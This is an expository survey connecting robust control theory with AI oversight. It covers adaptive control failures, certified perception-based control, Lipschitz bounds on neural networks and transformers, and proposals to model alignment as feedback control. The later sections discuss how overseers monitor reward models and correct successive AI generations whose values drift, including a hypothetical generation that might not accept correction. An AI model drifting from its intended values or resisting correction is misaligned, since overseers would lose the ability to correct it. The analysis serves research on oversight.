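Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* shows that, without a repair, the delay a standard adaptive loop can tolerate shrinks to zero as adaptation gets faster. As a repair, the paper adds a damping term to the adjustment rule and calculates how strong it must be to stabilise Rohrs's plant with a phase margin of 45°. The calculation uses the full plant, including the part the designer supposedly does not know. With that much damping and very fast adaptation, the output settles at about 90% of the commanded value. Nguyen concludes that such repairs have "largely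 ameliorated" the robustness problems but do not remove them entirely when the nature of the uncertainty is not fully known.

In 1988, Cusumano and Poolla designed an adaptive controller that gives the whole loop finite gain, but *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) says their bounds grow so fast with parameter uncertainty that they guarantee only negligible robustness. Recent work is more encouraging for particular classes of plant. *Beyond Nonlinear Small-Gain Design* (2026) extends a scheme that combines a dead zone, a single adjustable gain and a feedback term that strengthens as signals grow. The scheme prevents drift whatever the size of the disturbance, and for some systems it avoids the small-gain requirement.

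Unmodelled dynamics remain a problem when the model is learned. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled part stays below a threshold, and discusses using a neural network as the nominal model. A larger network may fit the plant better and leave less unmodelled, but it can also have a larger Lipschitz constant, which lowers the threshold. Nobody has yet worked out how these two effects balance for a given network.

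NASA gave adaptation a more limited role in its Space Launch System rocket. It kept a fixed controller and added an adaptive part that raises the gain when tracking errors are excessive and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. NASA tested the algorithm in 2013 on an F/A-18 aircraft that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. NASA (2015) describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins.

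### The loss of the X-15-3

Engineers often cite the crash of the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, as evidence against adaptive control. The aircraft broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving an adaptive flight control system. The system, called the MH-96, raised its gains until it detected signs of oscillation and then lowered them, so it did not use the adjustment rule that Rohrs and colleagues analysed.

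In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced much of the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by simulating an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the same simulated flight, and they concluded that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely. That conclusion is too strong, because they had designed the new controller for this type of fault, and the real fault also affected the pilot's instruments.

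Later NASA analysis traces the start of the accident to electrical arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for high altitude, which disturbed the aircraft's systems. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, lists the missing test and the failure to alert the pilot as causes, and the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. The aircraft had already come out of a spin when the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces from limit to limit, and the resulting loads broke it apart 17 seconds later.

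### When part of the loop keeps learning

Rohrs's example fails only one of the four conditions for a bounded-error guarantee, the one on the gain of the rest of the loop. That gain has no upper limit because the controller keeps learning.

An overseer may be in the same position if her tools keep learning, as a reward model does when a company repeatedly retrains it on new ratings. She cannot tell from a short trial whether the tool's gain, meaning how strongly it responds, will stay small, because the gain can grow over time. She can cap how much the tool may change, as the repairs do. But Hussain and colleagues could calculate a safe cap because they knew what the nominal model had left out, and an overseer of a language model rarely knows that.

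Recording the tool's parameters as well as its results would help. In the drift example, a log of α would have given several minutes' warning while the output still looked settled. But in the failure at 16.1 radians per second, the same log would have shown, until the loop diverged, values that were safe for a fixed controller.

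## A learned vision sensor with an error bound inside a control loop

A network that is trained in advance and left unchanged while the loop runs avoids the unlimited gain of an adaptive controller, but it still makes mistakes. A network that estimates a car's position from camera images may be accurate on the stretch of road where the training images were collected, and useless a few metres to the side. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) worked out when a controller can safely rely on such an estimate. To their knowledge, this was the first guarantee of its kind for a vision-based control system.

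### An error that grows with distance from the data

In this setting, the engineer knows the plant's linear equations but cannot measure its state directly. She has images and a learned function, called a perception map, that estimates part of the state, such as position, from each image. The difference between the estimate and the true value is the error e, which serves as the model error.

At a training point the engineer can calculate e, because she recorded the true state along with the image. Elsewhere she needs an assumption. If x is any state within a distance ρ (rho) of a training point x_d, then

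|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S|x − x_d|

S is the slope bound. It is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz constant because it compares other states only with training points. It implies the paper's first lemma, that the error at x is at most |e(x_d)| + S|x − x_d|, where x_d is a training point. If the error at a training point is 0.1 and S is 0.3, the error is at most 0.4 one unit away and at most 1.0 three units away.

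To estimate S, the engineer samples more states around each training point and takes the steepest slope she finds, Ŝ. The true maximum may lie between her samples, so Dean and colleagues add a safety margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + δ/τ) + Lδ/τ

Here every state in the region lies within δ of a sample, L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, and the steepest slope is assumed to occur at least τ from the training point. If the observed slope is 0.2, δ/τ = 0.1 and L = 0.8, the bound is 0.3.

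The margin depends on L, which the samples do not establish without further assumptions about smoothness, so the engineer cannot get a guaranteed S from data alone. The method can also need a lot of data. A grid around one training point needs (ρ/δ)ᵈ samples, where d is the number of state dimensions. If ρ is ten times δ, that is 100 samples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The number of pixels in the image does not affect the count.

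### Keeping the system where the estimate is good

The error bound is useful only if the system stays near the training data, and a second lemma limits how far it can stray. With a linear plant and a linear controller, the distance from the training data is at most what it would be with perfect sensing, plus g times the largest sensor error. The gain g measures how strongly sensor error moves the state, and the engineer can calculate it because she knows the plant and designed the controller. Distances and errors are measured by their peak values over time, since a car has to stay in its lane at every moment.

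The two bounds depend on each other, because a larger error pushes the system further out, where the error may be larger still. As an illustration, the argument can be reduced to single numbers. Let r be the furthest the system gets from the training data, r₀ the furthest it would get with perfect sensing, and ε the largest error at the training points. Then

error ≤ ε + Sr

r ≤ r₀ + g × error

These lines have the same form as the inequalities in the small-gain proof, with S and g as the two gains. If gS is below 1, the same steps give

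r ≤ (r₀ + gε) / (1 − gS)

If r₀ = 1, g = 2, ε = 0.1 and S = 0.3, then gS = 0.6 and r is at most 1.2/0.4 = 3. With each pass around the loop, the bound on the distance rises from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28 and eventually levels off at 3. The engineer must therefore have established the error bound out to distance 3, three times as far as the system would go with perfect sensing. If S is 0.6 instead, gS is 1.2 and the bound grows without limit, from 1 to 2.4 to 4.08 to 6.1 and beyond, so there is no guarantee.

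The error bound holds only near the data, and the system stays near the data only if the error is bounded. This dependence is not circular, because the state at each moment depends only on earlier errors. If those errors were all at most 1.0, the system is now within 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3 of the data, where the slope bound limits the next error to 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.0.

In this notation, the main theorem of Dean and colleagues guarantees that the system stays within ρ of the training data if

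g ≤ (1 − r₀/ρ) / (S + ε/ρ)

With the numbers above and ρ = 3, the limit on g is exactly 2. An engineer who had checked the slope only out to distance 2 would need a controller with g below about 1.43. The theorem covers the worst errors the slope bound allows, so it does not assume that the errors are random.

To get such a controller, they add this limit to the optimisation that designs it. As with the robust stability test, this makes tracking less accurate. A more ambitious task, with waypoints further apart or a route further from the training data, increases r₀ and so lowers the limit on g.

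The paper shows that, for one class of systems, the requirement to keep gS below 1 is exact, like the robust stability test. If gS reaches 1 in such a system, some error function with slope S stops the loop from settling at its target. The paper's example applies an LQG controller to a double integrator, a mass whose velocity the controller changes.

### The experiments

Dean and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. One used 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and the other used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the controller had to make a double integrator follow a repeating path in the plane, so the car in CARLA did not have realistic dynamics.

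The experiments tested three perception maps. A linear map located the circle. On the road, one map matched each image against a database of about 200 images with known positions, and another was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. The errors of all three grew with distance from the training data, roughly as the lemma assumes.

Across 200 runs per setting, the robust controllers kept the system in a bounded region around the training data. Two standard designs, LQG and L₁ control, drove the system out of that region until perception failed. The L₁ failure is more instructive because L₁ control assumes a fixed limit on the size of the error, whereas here the size of the worst error depended on where the controller took the system.

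The image-matching map may break the smoothness assumption, since its error can jump when it matches the wrong features. The robust controller was still safe with this map, but the theorem does not explain why.

### Safety filters that allow for sensor error

Much of the later work uses safety filters, which change an ordinary controller's command as little as possible to keep the system in a safe set. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the set and zero at its boundary. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and that limit shrinks to zero as h does.

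For example, suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall and the filter limits the robot's approach speed to 0.5h per second. At 4 metres, the robot may move at 2 metres per second. If the estimated distance could be wrong by a metre, the filter has to use 3 metres instead of 4, which lowers the limit to 1.5 metres per second. The filter then stops the robot at an estimated distance of 1 metre.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to a wide class of nonlinear systems. Its filter requires a safety margin that is proportional to the error bound and larger for stronger commands. The authors also calculate how densely engineers must collect training data. They need denser data where the safety condition leaves little slack. In a simulation of a Segway with a perception map trained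 on 800 images, the robust filter kept the Segway's tilt within limits and a standard filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to that run.

Other groups relaxed the assumptions. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, do not require the perception map to be smooth. They use samples to estimate a set that contains the true state with high probability, and search for a controller that is safe for the whole set. The search can fail if the perception map gives nearly the same reading for very different states, in which case the algorithm lists the readings that caused the failure. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that the true system stays safe when the controller has only an estimate of the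 state and its actuators have limited strength.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2019 approach to nonlinear systems and to features from a large pretrained vision network. The method fits a curve that bounds the error at each state, and the planner uses this bound to choose routes where the camera is more accurate. In a simulated car park, the car drove around an area that the overhead camera could hardly see. The controller violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.53% for one that planned as if its estimates were exact. On a real wheeled robot, all three runs stayed within the predicted limits.

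Leeman and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the error never exceeds the curve. In tests at 500 random states, the error stayed within a curve fitted to 50 calibration points 91.4% of the time. With 500 calibration points the figure rose to 99%, and with 1,500 it was still 99%. The fitting method lets a few calibration points lie above the curve to keep it smooth, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily raise coverage to 100%. They say the bound is most reliable near the calibration data.

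### When the error bound is wrong

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, simulated 54 driving scenarios in CARLA. The car was safe in all of them with perfect sensing, but with learned perception it crashed or left its lane in 45, all in bad weather. Their correction estimates the set of states that could have produced each reading and has the controller act as if the riskiest one were the true state. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the theorem did not apply.

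The same perception method did much better with some controllers than with others. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. On held-out data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but an engineer could not tell from that figure which controller would be safe.

The sensor's errors can also grow when the surroundings change, even if the system's state stays the same. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a perception network to locate small round obstacles from laser scans, then tested it on large square, triangular and star-shaped ones. With a standard safety filter, which assumes the sensor makes no errors, the collision rate rose from 0% to 18%. For a simulated four-legged robot with a camera, it rose from 2% to 97% when the researchers made the scene look foggy and replaced a sphere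 with a cube.

Their remedy is a margin that grows with a measure of the network's uncertainty, and it eliminated collisions in both tests. One version measures uncertainty by how much several separately trained networks disagree. Its margins were so large that the vehicle got stuck in 66.3% of the laser-scan runs. A version that calculates uncertainty from a single network got stuck in only 3.9%, but the range of distances it allowed for contained the true distance to the obstacle only about 21% of the time. A valid error bound therefore does not explain why this version avoided collisions. The direction of the errors or the simplicity of the task may have helped, and collisions could occur in a different task.

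Filters also differ in how they use a correct bound. If a robot could be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, no single steering command suits both possibilities, and a filter that requires one may make the robot hesitate. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) presents a filter that avoids this by learning how much margin to add. In simulations with large sensing errors, a quadrotor collided in 17.7% of runs with a standard filter and in none with the learned one. A four-legged robot stayed safe in all ten runs with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the standard one. However, the learned filter has no formal guarantee, and someone has to find the error bound it uses. Here the researchers set the bound to cover both the bias they had added and the robot's own drift.

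### What an overseer of a language model has, and what she lacks

The 2019 guarantee requires a measure of distance between states, a sensor error that changes smoothly with that distance, a plant with known equations, and a sensor that stays the same while the loop runs. Calibration also requires the true state, which is easy to get in a simulator and can be measured with motion-capture cameras in a laboratory.

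An overseer who trains a chatbot against a reward model can partly reproduce this setup. She can keep the reward model fixed during training, so it does not drift. She can pay raters to judge more answers similar to ones they have already judged, and measure how quickly the reward model's error grows as answers become less similar. She can also limit how far training moves the chatbot, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence between its current and original distributions of answers.

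She has no measure of distance between texts with which the reward model's error is known to change slowly, and S would mean something only with such a measure. Two positions ten centimetres apart on a road produce similar images and, usually, similar errors, but adding the word "not" to an answer changes only a few characters and may reverse its meaning. Other measures of distance between texts exist, but she would have to test whether the error changes slowly with them. Even with a suitable measure, sampling on a grid would be infeasible if the texts varied in more than a few dimensions.

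Random sampling avoids the grid but gives a weaker result. Dean and colleagues (2019) warn that statistical bounds usually cover the average error, while a safety guarantee needs a bound on the worst error, and that some measures of extreme risk need billions of samples to support 99.999% reliability. They also note that data collected under one controller may not represent what the next controller will see. Similarly, a chatbot's answers after training may differ from those that raters judged.

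We also still lack the gain g, although researchers can compute certificates for some small neural controllers. Human raters are a poorer reference than motion capture, because collecting more ratings does not correct a mistake the raters share.

Without g, the overseer cannot prove in advance that the chatbot's answers will stay within the range where she has tested the reward model during training. But unlike the driver of a car, she can pause at intervals, have people judge a sample of the new answers, and continue only if the reward model still agrees with them. These checks can replace the calculation of g only if the chatbot changes little between them, and they still provide little evidence about rare answers that no rater sees.

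## Gain bounds for neural networks, from small controllers to language models

The guarantee for a learned vision sensor depended on a controller whose gain the engineer could calculate. If the controller is itself a neural network, she needs a bound on how strongly the network responds to its inputs, or some other proof that the loop is stable. Such proofs exist for networks with a few dozen units. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) shows how to compute a region of starting states from which a small neural controller is guaranteed to stabilise its plant, even if the plant's model is partly wrong. For transformers, the networks behind language models, the known bounds are infinite or too large to use, except in models that are very small or predict text poorly.

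### Replacing a network with inequalities

A typical neural controller alternates between a linear step, which forms weighted sums of its inputs, and a nonlinear step, which passes each sum through an activation function. Yin and colleagues keep the linear steps unchanged and replace each activation function with an inequality that it always satisfies.

Their networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Its graph lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope 1, so an input v and its output w satisfy

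w(v − w) ≥ 0

Engineers call this a sector bound, after the wedge between the two lines. A proof that uses only this inequality holds for every function in the wedge, just as a robust stability proof holds for every plant in the uncertainty set. The wedge is narrower if the inputs stay small. For inputs from −1 to 1, for example, tanh lies between lines of slope 0.76 and 1.

A plant with one variable shows why the narrower wedge matters. At each step, x becomes 1.2x + u, and the controller sets u = −tanh x. Without the controller, x grows by 20% a step, so the plant has no finite gain and the small-gain theorem does not apply. If tanh x is written as sx, each step multiplies x by 1.2 − s. The full wedge allows s = 0, which would let x grow, so it cannot be used to prove that x shrinks. But if x lies between −4.9 and 4.9, s is at least 0.204 and x shrinks at every step. It therefore stays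 in that interval, and the same bound on s holds at the next step. From x = 6, however, the controller can subtract at most 1, so x moves to 6.2 and keeps growing.

With several variables, an ellipsoid replaces the interval. A computer searches for an ellipsoid in which the sector bounds hold and every step moves the state further inwards. Every starting state in such an ellipsoid is safe, but a failed search does not show whether any given starting state is safe or unsafe.

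The plant's model error enters the same calculation. Suppose Δ has gain at most 0.1, with input p and output q. Up to any moment, the energy of the output is then at most a hundredth of the energy of the input:

Σ (0.01p² − q²) ≥ 0

This is an example of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), an inequality on squares and products of signals summed over time. A gain bound is the simplest IQC. Others capture information that a gain bound omits, such as delays, limits on an actuator's strength, or how steep an activation function can be.

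### What engineers can certify

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants, an inverted pendulum and the steering of a car at 28 metres per second. Each controller was a neural network with two layers of 32 tanh units, trained by reinforcement learning. For the pendulum, they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as model error. This difference is at most 8.7% of the angle within about 42 degrees of upright. For the car, they allowed a 10% error in the steering actuator and certified a region of starting states on a straight road. Adding an IQC on the slope of tanh enlarged that region.

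In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020), Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues compared Yin's method with the small-gain theorem. Their aircraft model has a gain of 30.8, so the theorem requires a controller with a gain below about 0.032. They first met this limit by capping the gain of each of the network's three weight matrices at 0.31, since 0.31³ is about 0.030, but the controller performed poorly. They then capped only the two hidden layers, at 1 each, and the output layer's gain reached 24 in training. This made the bound on the controller's gain about 740 times the theorem's limit. Yin's method still certified stability for a region of starting states, and the controller performed almost as well as an unrestricted one.

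*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) builds the guarantee into training. After each update, the algorithm replaces the controller with a nearby one that passes the test. One of the plants is a flexible rod on a cart, modeled as rigid with an error of at most 0.1. The neural network controller, with 16 activation functions, earned much more reward than a linear controller with the same guarantee.

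In the pendulum task, where the reward penalised only effort, networks trained without the constraint learned to apply no torque and didn't stabilise the pendulum. The constrained controller stabilised it, but its training became less reliable as the network grew. Its average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.00 with 8 activation functions to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. Junnarkar and colleagues chose the error bound of 0.1 so that the uncertainty set would include the flexible rod, whose equations they knew.

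### Why the bounds explode with depth

For a larger network, the easiest approach is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds. A hundred layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, for the whole network.

The product of the layers' bounds is often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so their joint Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their bounds is 4. With fifty such pairs, the joint constant is still 1, but the product is about 10³⁰.

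Transformers also use residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that if the layer has constant L, the sum can have a constant as large as 1 + L. Each residual connection around a layer with constant 1 can therefore double the bound.

Calculating the exact constant avoids this looseness but can take impractically long. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, each pattern of active units gives a different linear function. A network with 64 units can have 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 2 × 10¹⁹, and the exact constant is the steepest slope among the patterns that occur. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding it is NP-hard even for two layers. For three layers, even estimating it within any fixed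 factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Like the hardness result for μ, both of these apply to the worst case.

### Attention has no global bound

Transformers represent each token, a word or part of a word, by a vector. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens in its context. The weights depend on products between vectors, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this dependence makes the Lipschitz constant of standard attention infinite.

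A small example shows the cause. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and each is weighted by the exponential of its product with the first. The first number is 0, so all three weights are equal and the first token's weighted average is 0. If the first number rises to 0.01, the weights shift towards 10 and the average becomes about 0.67, a change 67 times as large as the change in the input. With 100 and −100 as the other numbers, the ratio for small changes is about 6,700. The ratio has no upper limit because the numbers can be arbitrarily large.

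The vectors in a real language model have a maximum length because the set of possible inputs is finite, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. They quote a gain bound for this case that grows roughly with the square of that length and the square root of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens with vectors of length up to 30 and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for a single attention layer is about 99,000.

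Researchers have also changed the attention formula. One version computes the weights from distances between vectors instead of their products. Its bound no longer depends on how long the vectors are, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound still grows with the number of tokens.

### Language models trained with a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built transformers from parts with known bounds and limited the weight matrices throughout training. Each of the N layers outputs (N − 1)/N times its input plus 1/N times its block's output, which slows the growth of the overall bound with depth. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 2, each layer's constant is at most 1 + 1/N, and the product over all N layers stays below 2.72.

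However, the Lipschitz constant of an attention block depends on the size of its input signals. Newhouse and colleagues could not get good performance while limiting those signals to size 1, and if the signals are allowed to grow, the bound again rises steeply with depth.

A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of held-out characters correctly. The next experiments used models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. These models predict the next token rather than the next character, so their accuracies are not comparable with the Shakespeare result.

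| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard baseline) | Infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the baseline used four times as much training text. The 145-million-parameter models are tiny by current standards, and a deeper model with the same weight limits would normally have an even larger bound.

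A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees very little. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), if a classifier's top score leads the next by M and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the answer. With M = 10, this limit is about 0.7 when L = 10 and about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴ when L = 10²⁶⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

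### A large bound does not mean a sensitive model

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper limit on the model's sensitivity, so it does not show that any input produces a response that large. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that it is far too high, because the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. This evidence is indirect, since small activations can still change abruptly.

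An attack on a network gives a lower limit on its sensitivity. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier's top score leads by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the pixels erases that lead. The lead falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of change, so this network really is sensitive near that image. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified distance on the same image is 0.24. The true sensitivity of any network lies between the steepest change found and the bound proved. For large language models, nobody has brought those two figures close together.

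The 10²⁶⁴ bound is too large for an overseer to use in a small-gain argument, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Takase's aircraft controller exceeded the small-gain limit by a factor of 740 and was still provably stable near its target. That proof needed a more detailed description of the network, and nobody has a comparable description of a large transformer.

The bound must also match the way she intervenes. If she edits the model's instructions, she needs a bound on how its answers respond to changes in its inputs. If she retrains it, she needs to know how its answers respond to changes in its weights, and how the weights respond to her scores. Newhouse and colleagues explain that sensitivity to weights depends on sensitivity to inputs, because a change to an early layer's weights reaches the output through all the later layers. A loose bound on how those layers respond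 to their inputs therefore also loosens the bound on retraining.

### Designs with a constant of 1

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) describes a transformer whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, in a limited sense. Each layer moves a token's vector one step downhill on a convex (bowl-shaped) function. If the step is short enough for the bowl's curvature, two points that both step downhill end up no further apart than they started. A stack of any number of these layers therefore also has a constant of at most 1, without the shrinking shares that Newhouse and colleagues used.

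The constant of 1 applies when one token changes and the context it attends to stays fixed. Editing a prompt also changes the context, and for that case Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite. Its value depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs. They also prove that the design can approximate any function that obeys the same limits, provided the inputs are bounded. The theorem does not establish whether a good language model obeys those limits.

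As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified against input changes as large as those that convolutional image networks can withstand. They cite LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-bounded image network scaled to a billion parameters, so size alone is probably not the obstacle.

A guarantee that is correct on paper can still fail in software. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can amplify its input approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified distance. Researchers checking one widely used certifier constructed a case in which it declared a model robust on 98.42% of test images of digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

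### Texts have no natural distance

Stating a Lipschitz constant requires a way to measure changes in input and output. For a pendulum, the angle is an obvious choice. For text, Furuya and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts by how far, on average, the token vectors must move to turn one into the other. Replacing one word in a context of 1,000 tokens then counts for a thousandth of the distance between the two words' vectors, even if that word is the "not" in an instruction.

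Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions instead. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that bounds each layer's constant in terms of edit distance and certifies that a text classifier's answer will stay the same after a stated number of edits. This is useful for a spam filter, whose output should not change because of a misspelling. But a model certified to behave the same under any single edit would have to respond in the same way to "Do not delete the backups" and "Do delete the backups".

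A low gain is not always desirable. If two instructions are close by the chosen measure but require opposite actions, a model that follows both correctly must have a high gain between them. The overseer wants the model to respond strongly to differences that matter and weakly to the rest, and a single Lipschitz constant cannot specify both.

The same difficulty affects the output. A language model assigns scores to possible next words, and a bound on its gain limits how much those scores can change. If "keep" scores 5.00 and "delete" 4.99, and the model always picks the top word, raising the score of "delete" by 0.02 reverses the choice. The model then reads the chosen word as part of its next input, so the rest of the answer may also differ. With random sampling, the probabilities change gradually, but each answer still contains one word or the other. For an agent that runs commands on a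 computer, a tiny change in a score can determine whether it deletes the backups. Theorems about the stability of AI agents that assume a gain bound must therefore specify a distance that reflects such consequences.

An overseer could define the distance between two answers by how different their effects would be. To calculate it, she would need to predict those effects, probably with human raters or another model. The distance would then be a proxy too, and she would have to bound its error.

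## Proposals to treat AI alignment as feedback control

Training a chatbot on human ratings forms a feedback loop. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the language model as the plant and the reward model as the source of the feedback signal. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats a language model as a system with an internal state, which outside controllers can monitor and correct. Some researchers want to go further and use control theory to design the oversight of AI systems and prove that it works. Their proposals differ in how much of robust control they use, and none includes a measured bound on a language model's error.

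### Ten layers and a linear example

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research depends too much on observations of particular models and needs formal control theory. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware at the bottom, through training, behaviour and interpretability, to groups of AI systems and public policy at the top. Each layer would have its own controller and provide a guarantee to the layer above, such as a limit on the lower layer's gain. An engineer could combine such limits using the small-gain theorem, but nobody has useful limits for the layers that contain a large language model.

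His worked example covers two of the layers, training and behaviour:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the change training makes to them, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. ξ and v are random noise, and c determines how much each weight contributes to the score. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a regulator uses the estimate to choose u. This is an LQG design, and Doyle showed that such designs have no guaranteed margin. Perrier lists robust control among the available tools, but the example relies on the optimality of LQG and includes no margin calculation.

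With a single weight, the loop stays stable for any true c between zero and twice the assumed value, so the example is not fragile. With more weights it has a different problem, because one score reveals only one combination of them. Noise keeps changing the other combinations, and the filter's uncertainty about them grows without limit. The equation for the filter's steady state then has no solution, unless the noise affects only one combination of weights.

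In practice, developers can read a model's weights, so they do not need a filter to estimate them. They are unsure how the weights determine behaviour and what behaviour to aim for, but the example treats both as known.

### Correcting one generation after another

A more ambitious argument for feedback concerns AI systems that build their own successors. Even if small flaws in a system's values would otherwise grow with each generation, developers might not need to specify those values perfectly at the start, because they could test each generation and correct it before it builds the next. Engineers get spacecraft to Mars in a similar way. They cannot aim a rocket accurately enough at launch, so they measure the spacecraft's course and correct it on the way.

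As a made-up example, let x be the distance between a generation's values and acceptable ones. Suppose building the next generation multiplies x by 1.5 and adds a new deviation of at most 1. Without correction, x can grow from zero to about 113 in ten generations.

Now suppose that developers remove 80% of the deviation they measure, and that their measurement is wrong by at most 0.5. Then

|xₙ₊₁| ≤ 1.5 × (0.2|xₙ| + 0.8 × 0.5) + 1 = 0.3|xₙ| + 1.6

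In the long run, x stays within about 1.6/0.7 = 2.3. The starting point hardly matters, since an initial deviation of 10 contributes only 0.02 after five generations.

The argument therefore replaces the requirement for a perfect specification with several weaker ones. Developers need tests that detect misalignment, training methods that reliably reduce it, enough time between generations to use both, and a first generation that accepts correction. Nobody has measured the equivalents of 1.5, 80% or 0.5 for a real AI system.

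### Input-to-state stability

The loop in this example is input-to-state stable. In such a system, the effect of the starting point fades, and what remains is limited by the size of the disturbances. Formally,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D)

where D is the size of the largest disturbance up to time t. The function β shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ increases with D and is zero when there are no disturbances. In the example, β is 0.3ⁿ|x₀| after n generations, and γ comes to 2.3. A finite gain gives a similar limit, but γ does not have to be proportional to D.

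A loop can be stable when there are no disturbances and still lack this property. For example, if xₙ₊₁ = 0.5xₙ(1 + d), then x halves at every step when the disturbance d is zero, but grows by half at every step when d stays at 2.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, use input-to-state stability to describe machines and networks that a language model supervises. The language model chooses settings every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller does the fast work. In a heated building, for instance, the language model might choose the target temperature while a thermostat maintains it. The survey gives a template with two conditions:

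1. With ideal settings, the loop is input-to-state stable against errors in the controller's command.
2. The language model's settings differ from the ideal ones by a bounded amount, at least with high probability.

The system then stays near its target, at a distance that depends on the language model's error and the time between its decisions. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because each application needs its own proof.

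They multiply the error in the settings by a Lipschitz constant to bound the error in the command. This works for a target temperature, since a mistake of 3 degrees changes the thermostat's command by a limited amount. However, they also let the language model choose the controller's gains. If the command is −θx, an error of δ in θ changes the command by δx, which grows with x. No single Lipschitz constant covers every x, and the error can destabilise the loop as d did above. This case needs a small-gain argument, with a limit on δ itself.

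A bound that holds only with high probability for each decision also becomes less reliable over many decisions. If the error has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding its limit at each decision, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand decisions is 63%. The control loop may recover afterwards, but the error may already have caused harm, such as a robot arm hitting someone.

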